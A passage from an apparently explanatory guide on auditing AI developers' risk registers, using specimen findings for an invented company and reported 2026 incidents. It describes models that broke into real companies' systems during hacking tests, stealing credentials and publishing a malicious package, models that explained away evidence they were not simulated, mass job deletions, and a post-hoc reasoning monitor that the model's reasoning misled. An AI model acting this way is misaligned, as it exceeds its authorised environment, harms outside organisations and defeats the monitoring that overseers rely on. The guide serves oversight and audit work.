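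A near miss can even make people less careful. In experiments that Dillon and Tinsley published in 2008, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't, apparently because the good outcomes made the danger feel smaller. The manager who says the April test did no harm may be making this mistake. The Macondo team had a near miss six weeks before the blowout and no longer used its risk register for analysis.

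AI developers could easily have the same blind spot as the airlines. Anthropic wrote in April that it was less likely to investigate model failures that were rare and had "no clear path to a major negative incident". A large developer needs some rule like this because it sees too many odd failures to investigate them all. But a novel hazard is often rare at first, and people may see no path to disaster because nobody has looked for one.

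The filters that decide which events people see can have a similar bias. The same document describes two occasions when Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. A first monitor flagged both, but a second stage did not pass them on to researchers, probably because it concentrated on the company's high-risk pathways. Anthropic's August report describes another mass deletion, by an agent that the monitoring did not cover. As rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out, staff learned about that agent only because the jobs disappeared.

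An auditor should therefore sample the events the company dismissed and ask what would have happened in each with one fewer safeguard or a little less luck. In the example company's April test, an engineer happened to be watching when the model reached the internet. If the test had run overnight, the model might have had hours to look for a target.

### Whether anyone recorded the testing hazard beforehand

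The 2026 break-ins are a real test of whether companies update their risk registers after new evidence, at least for Anthropic, which has published far more about its cases than Meta has. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a target computer to find hidden information.

- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abandon its task.
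- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In four runs it took passwords and other credentials, and reached several hundred rows of real data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

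In a risk register's terms, Anthropic's published assessments described this hazard's cause and a weak control, but not the event or the victims. None of the four threat models in its February risk report concerned tests that reach outside systems. In the April update, Anthropic warned that a model as capable as Mythos Preview might escape from wrongly configured test environments, and acknowledged that automated monitoring did not cover most evaluations. But its example was a model running jobs on Anthropic's own computers, with no mention of harm to other companies.

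Anthropic's September assessment attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. Earlier system cards had already described milder forms of both, but Anthropic wrote that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and that could not be solved within the exercise's limits.

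Outsiders had also described the general danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* matches Anthropic's case to "unauthorized resource acquisition", a warning sign from a loss-of-control framework. A register with an entry under that heading might have deserved partial credit, but the entry probably would not have prompted anyone to check a supplier's network settings, which would have prevented these break-ins.

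### What changed in the published assessments

Anthropic responded quickly once it had a reason to investigate. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began, and found the first three incidents on 24 July. It told Irregular and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July, then published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

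The August risk report raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The Next Web quotes the report as attributing the change to the recent disclosures and adding that Anthropic's arguments "likely still support" the old rating. A new rating with a dated cause counts as an update. But the report kept the same eight pathways to harm as February's, and none of them covers a test that reaches outside systems.

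The August report also came too early to include the full explanation. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A register entry written in July would have named the misconfiguration as the main cause. It would have needed a second update in September to add the model's behaviour, which sealing the test environment doesn't correct.

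Anthropic made substantial changes to its controls. It built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test, and asked outside testers to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed. Prompts must now state what is off limits. These measures should reduce the likelihood of another break-in, but two of Anthropic's own results argue against a large cut in the remaining-risk score:

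- In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time.
- A new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated. The new blocking monitors did catch the behaviour reliably.

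Anthropic has promised to say more about security in its next risk report, due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027 under the company's own schedule. An auditor should check whether that report adds a pathway covering harm to outsiders during testing, with an estimate of its likelihood.

The other developers have provided much less to assess. Meta's spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had promised "a full retrospective". In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026), NPR's reporter called the statement very brief and vague. The Indian Express reported in September that Google had also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests. These statements establish that the events happened, but not whether either company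 had foreseen them or changed a risk assessment afterwards.

### What outsiders cannot know

The hazard may have been in one of the developers' private registers all along. An engineer at Anthropic could also have proposed an entry on suppliers' test environments in 2025 and had it rejected. Rejecting the entry would be a worse failure than never having thought of the hazard, but the public record would look the same in either case.

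Rep. Casar's office wrote on 2 September that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone had warned it about such an incident, who was responsible for reading the network logs, or what its rules for escalating incidents to senior managers were. The office also asked how often in the past year an Anthropic model had acted outside its authorised environment. That figure would help show whether these events were isolated or were just the ones that reached other companies. Anthropic's September assessment described a much wider search of its transcripts, but it mostly covered the models' behaviour, not how the company had handled earlier warnings.

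METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents and may answer some of these questions. Anthropic says that METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period and that employees may share confidential information with it. This access depends on an agreement with the company. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter to Meta calling for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations, which would make such information less dependent on each company's consent.

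An internal auditor could answer the main question in an afternoon by opening the last version of the register saved before OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 and searching it for evaluations, suppliers and internet access. If an entry existed, the auditor would then ask its owner what they had done about it.

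## Writing up gaps and reaching a conclusion

The auditor of the example company now has a table of uncovered subdomains, a rescored cyberattack entry and five events that were missing from the register or entered late. Managers can't do much with these results until the auditor explains what should have happened, why it didn't and what harm could follow.

### The parts of a finding

A finding is a gap between the agreed criteria and the condition, which is the auditors' term for the actual state of affairs. For each gap, the IIA requires auditors to work out the potential effects, look for the root cause with managers' help and judge the gap's significance. They must also decide whether to recommend a remedy themselves or have management propose one.

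A finding's effect can be a harm that hasn't happened yet. Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a training module, defines effect as a measure of "actual or potential consequences". Similarly, under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, the severity of a weakness depends on the errors it could let through, whether or not any have occurred. So a manager doesn't answer the finding by replying that the April test did no harm.

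To find the root cause, the auditor keeps asking why. The register has no entry for models breaking into outside systems because nobody proposed one after April. Nobody proposed one because three teams each thought the network was another team's job, and no rule assigns an owner to hazards that cross teams. An auditor who stopped at the first answer would recommend adding an entry, and the next hazard of this kind would be left out for the same reason.

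Missing records can be a finding too. Under GAO's *Conducting the Engagement*, part of the US government's auditing standards, auditors should consider whether a weakness in the organisation explains the lack of evidence. If a company keeps no log of rejected risks, the resulting lack of evidence should not spare it from criticism.

### Four kinds of gap

| Gap | Example | What the auditor has to show | Suitable remedy |
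|---|---|---|---|
| Missing hazard | No entry covers customers' agents passing one another harmful instructions | The hazard is within scope and matters under the criteria | Assess the hazard and give it an owner |
| Missing scenario | The entry on data-centre outages ignores hospital patients | A credible outcome far worse than the recorded one | Rescore the existing entry |
| Broken process | The register missed or was late for five of 12 events | A pattern, or a rule that would produce one | Change the rule, or who applies it |
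| Documented exclusion | The company left out concentration of power because its threshold counts only deaths and damage from a single incident | Why the reason is weak, next to management's case for it | Ask the board to decide |

Confusing missing risks with failures in the update process leads to the wrong remedy. If the auditor reported five late updates as five missing risks, managers could add five rows to the register without fixing the process.

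A documented exclusion needs the most careful wording. The company considered the risk and applied its own rule, so it would be unfair to write that it overlooked the risk. The auditor should give management's reason in full and then explain the disagreement. The IIA suggests that each side can attach a formal statement to the report if they can't agree. An exclusion leaves less to debate if it breaks an outside rule, such as the EU Code's requirement to assess harmful manipulation.

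### Ranking gaps by the harm they could hide

The IIA's standard requires auditors to consider both likelihood and impact when they judge a finding. Multiplying the two would repeat the risk matrix's mistake in the audit report, and the standard doesn't require it. The head of internal audit sets the method, which can also consider the company's risk tolerance and other factors important to the company.

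The IIA's December 2025 guide, *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services*, gives three examples of high-priority findings: a high likelihood of a material error in the accounts, a breach of the law and a serious operational breakdown. None covers mass casualties, so an AI developer needs its own definition of high priority, and the guide advises getting the board to agree to it.

One workable rule is to rate a gap high if it could hide a scenario above the company's threshold for catastrophe, however unlikely, provided the auditor can write out a credible path from the gap to the harm. Without that condition, an imaginative auditor could rate almost everything high. Gaps that could hide serious but smaller harm would be medium, and the rest low.

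If a report gave equal space to all nine subdomains missing from the example register, most of it would cover matters like slower answers in some languages.

The PCAOB notes that a company can generally overstate a balance by no more than the recorded amount, but could understate it by more. Similarly, when a register omits a risk, no recorded figure limits how wrong the register might be.

Several modest findings can also add up to a serious one. Under AS 2201, weaknesses that affect the same account may together amount to a material weakness, the most serious category, even if each is less severe alone. In the example, the missing entry on break-ins, the missing entry on multi-agent risks and the five late updates all concern AI agents. The auditor should report them separately, so that each has a remedy, but begin with the problem they share, which is that the company doesn't reliably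 notice new risks from agents.

### A specimen finding

This invented finding is dated 7 December 2026.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | The register has no entry for models breaking into outside systems during tests |
| Criterion | The company agreed to consider incidents at other developers and to update the register within 30 days of relevant evidence |
| Condition | None of the 60 entries in the version of 31 October 2026 describes this event. The loss-of-control entry covers only agents that customers use. A model reached the internet from a supposedly sealed test in April, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins in July. The register's history shows no change or decision after either |
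| Cause | Three teams each believed that another was responsible for the test network, and no rule assigns hazards that cross teams |
| Consequence | A model with strong hacking skills could disrupt a hospital or power network before staff noticed. In April, an engineer happened to be watching. More than 50 people could die. Nobody has estimated the likelihood |
| Rating | High, because of the possible harm; confidence in the path is low |
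| Recommendations | 1. From today, run no hacking test until someone outside the evaluation team confirms that it is sealed (head of evaluations). 2. By 18 December, name an owner who can stop any test (chief executive). 3. By 29 January 2027, adopt a rule for assigning hazards that cross teams (head of risk). 4. By 12 February, write the entry, with a severe scenario and a range for likelihood (the new owner) |
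| Management's response | Accepts all four recommendations, but considers the rating too high because the April test harmed nobody |

The new entry comes last because it does the least to prevent a break-in. The auditor should have raised the first recommendation on the day the problem was found. If managers act before the report comes out, the IIA requires the auditor to acknowledge what they did. The report must also say who is responsible for each action and give the planned dates.

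The rating is debatable, because none of the break-ins that developers disclosed in 2026 was catastrophic and a reader may find the path to 50 deaths unlikely. But the auditor has written out that path, so managers can challenge specific steps in it, for example by showing that test models can't reach hospital networks.

### From findings to an overall conclusion

The IIA requires auditors to give an overall conclusion on whether the company's processes are effective, which must acknowledge those that are. The conclusion should reflect the combined significance of the findings, and the IIA guide warns that one high-rated finding may outweigh several low-rated ones. The guide also says that calling an activity satisfactory despite significant problems would be misleading.

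The two professions differ on how much one serious finding should count. Under AS 2201, a single material weakness requires the auditor to give an adverse opinion. The IIA guide is more lenient. In one of its examples, poor testing of software changes caused a major incident, but the conclusion is only "needs improvement" because a basic framework exists.

Every frontier developer's register probably omits at least one important hazard, so under the stricter rule every thorough audit would end in "unsatisfactory" and boards would stop paying attention. The rule looks right for catastrophic risks, but a better one might reserve "unsatisfactory" for a catastrophic risk above the company's own limit that the board hasn't addressed, or a process fault that will keep producing serious gaps. A single missing hazard in an otherwise good search would then mean "needs improvement". The example company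 meets both conditions for "unsatisfactory".

A specimen conclusion for it might read:

> The audit's rating is unsatisfactory because the company does not reliably notice new risks from AI agents, and its scoring kept the risk of a large-scale cyberattack from reaching the board. The auditors examined the 60-entry register of 31 October 2026 against seven criteria agreed with the board. Of the eight subdomains in the March 2026 MIT AI Risk Repository that they judged potentially catastrophic, the register fully covers four, partly covers two and omits two (multi-agent risks and concentration of power). The company disputes the finding on concentration of power. Three experts put the yearly chance of the cyberattack at 0.01%, 0.5% and 5%. The median is five times the company's limit of 0.1%. The company updated the register on time for seven of 12 relevant events from January to September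 2026, including all those about outages, lawsuits and misuse by customers. The five failures all concerned what agents might do by themselves. The auditors compared the register with published lists, read its history, interviewed owners and had a second group repeat one hazard session. These methods would probably miss a hazard that nobody has described. The conclusion does not cover models or agent permissions introduced after 31 October.

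The worst problems are in the first sentence because that is the one people will quote.

### Sentences an auditor can defend

Someone else could check this conclusion: "Two auditors, who worked separately and then settled their differences, found at least a partial match in the register of 31 October 2026 for 15 of the 24 subdomains in the March 2026 MIT repository." It claims less than "The register is complete", which an auditor could not defend even after finding no gaps.

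A reader might apply the result to next spring's model if the date were missing, or think the entry on data-centre outages covers harm to patients if the word "partial" were left out.

Writing "No other gaps came to light" is nearly as bad. The PCAOB tells auditors not to report that they noted no lesser deficiencies, because the audit isn't designed to find them all. The IIA's 2017 standards also stated clearly that audit procedures "do not guarantee that all significant risks will be identified". The IIA's *Two-Way Mapping* (2024), which links the old rules to the new ones, matches this to a vaguer statement in the new ones that auditors aren't expected to be infallible. An auditor of catastrophic risks would do better to use the old wording.

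The conclusion should also state any restrictions on the auditor's work. When a company restricts an audit of its financial controls, the PCAOB requires the auditor to withdraw or give no opinion. Internal auditors have to explain the restriction but can still report. For example, if lawyers withheld the log of exclusions, an internal auditor could report the missing hazards but should give no view on whether the company had good reason to leave them out.

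### When management accepts too much risk

The chief executive might read the report and decide to leave the cyberattack safeguards as they are until after a spring launch. If the risk exceeds the company's appetite or tolerance, Standard 11.5 requires the head of internal audit, whom the IIA calls the chief audit executive, to first seek agreement with the manager responsible for it. If that fails, the chief audit executive must take the matter to senior management and, if they don't resolve it, to the board. The chief audit executive should record the risk, the reason for concern, management's reason for not acting, the date and the name of the person who accepted the risk.

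The cyberattack is a fairly easy case, because the company has a limit and the median estimate exceeds it. The missing entry on break-ins is harder, because managers could argue that it exceeds no limit, since nobody has estimated how likely a break-in is. The previous rule, the IIA's *Standard 2600*, applied to any risk that "may be unacceptable to the organization", so reasonable doubt would have been enough. The 2024 wording sets a firmer test, which suits companies with clear limits, but most AI developers' published frameworks don't have them.

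The board can close this loophole in advance by agreeing that any risk with a credible scenario above the catastrophe threshold and no likelihood estimate counts as exceeding tolerance until somebody produces an estimate. The chief audit executive can also rely on the opening sentence of Standard 11.5, which requires them to communicate unacceptable levels of risk and doesn't mention a numerical limit.

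The procedure ends with the board, which decides what to do. The IIA says explicitly that the chief audit executive isn't responsible for resolving the risk. This is sensible, because auditors who ran the safeguards would be auditing their own work, but it offers little protection if the board shares the chief executive's enthusiasm for the launch. Gomez and colleagues point out that signatories of the EU Code must report assessments of their risk processes to the board or an equivalent body, so their directors at least couldn't claim they were uninformed.

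### How a sound conclusion can still mislead

The IIA guide acknowledges that a conclusion may look like a guarantee and recommends disclaimers, such as a reminder that audits don't identify every deficiency. That reminder is true of every audit, so readers learn to skip it. It also protects the auditor more than the reader, which is close to what Power meant by secondary risk management. Naming a specific gap, such as "Nobody examined contractors' tools", is more useful because a director can ask for someone to examine them.

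People tend to drop even specific limits when they summarise. The example's coverage result might become "15 of 24 AI risks covered" on a slide and "benchmarked against MIT" in a letter to investors. Auditors can't prevent this entirely, but they can write the one-line summary themselves, read the board's slides before the meeting and check the minutes afterwards.

Managers can also satisfy the wording of a finding without reducing the risk. The easiest response to "no entry covers break-ins" is to add an entry about break-ins, with an owner, a score and a review date. This closes the finding and improves the next coverage figure, but the tests run as before. The manager need not be acting in bad faith, since someone with 20 open findings will naturally start with the ones that take ten minutes.

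### Following up

The IIA requires auditors to ask about progress, carry out follow-up assessments according to risk and track the status of each action. They can check a selection of completed actions, but for a high-rated finding about a catastrophic risk, they should check every one and look for a change in what people do as well as a new document.

In this invented follow-up from April 2027, management has marked all four actions in the specimen finding as closed.

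| Action | Management's evidence | What the auditor found | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that tests are sealed | Signed forms for all 20 tests | Staff signed six of the forms after the test had begun | No |
| Name an owner who can stop tests | A name in the register | The owner stopped a test in February over the evaluation team's objections | Yes |
| Assign hazards that cross teams | A written rule | Two of the three such hazards reported since January have no owner | No |
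| Write the entry | Entry 61 | A severe scenario, a range for likelihood and notes from the people who estimated it | Yes |

An auditor who checked only that the documents existed would have closed all four. The two failures also concern the actions most likely to prevent harm, so reporting "two of four confirmed" would understate the problem.

The follow-up shouldn't just repeat the first audit, because managers now know what the auditor looks for. The PCAOB advises financial auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them. Here the auditor could choose new events, a list the company hasn't seen and different risk owners. It also helps to compare the number of new entries with the number of changed decisions. If the company added eight entries but didn't delay a test, withdraw a permission or approve a new expense, that would suggest it has been trying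 to satisfy the auditor rather than manage its risks.

When an action is overdue, the auditor has to get an explanation, and the chief audit executive has to decide whether the delay means senior management has accepted a risk above the company's tolerance. In the example, the rule for hazards that cross teams exists but still isn't working three months after its deadline. If managers have no convincing plan to fix it, the matter should go to the board by the same route as the cyberattack.

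The follow-up may also expose a mistake by the auditor, such as counting an entry as a full match when it had no severe scenario. If the mistake is significant, the chief audit executive must promptly send a correction to everyone who received the original report. Missing a hazard that nobody had described by October 2026 would not be such a mistake, provided the conclusion gave its date, lists and methods.
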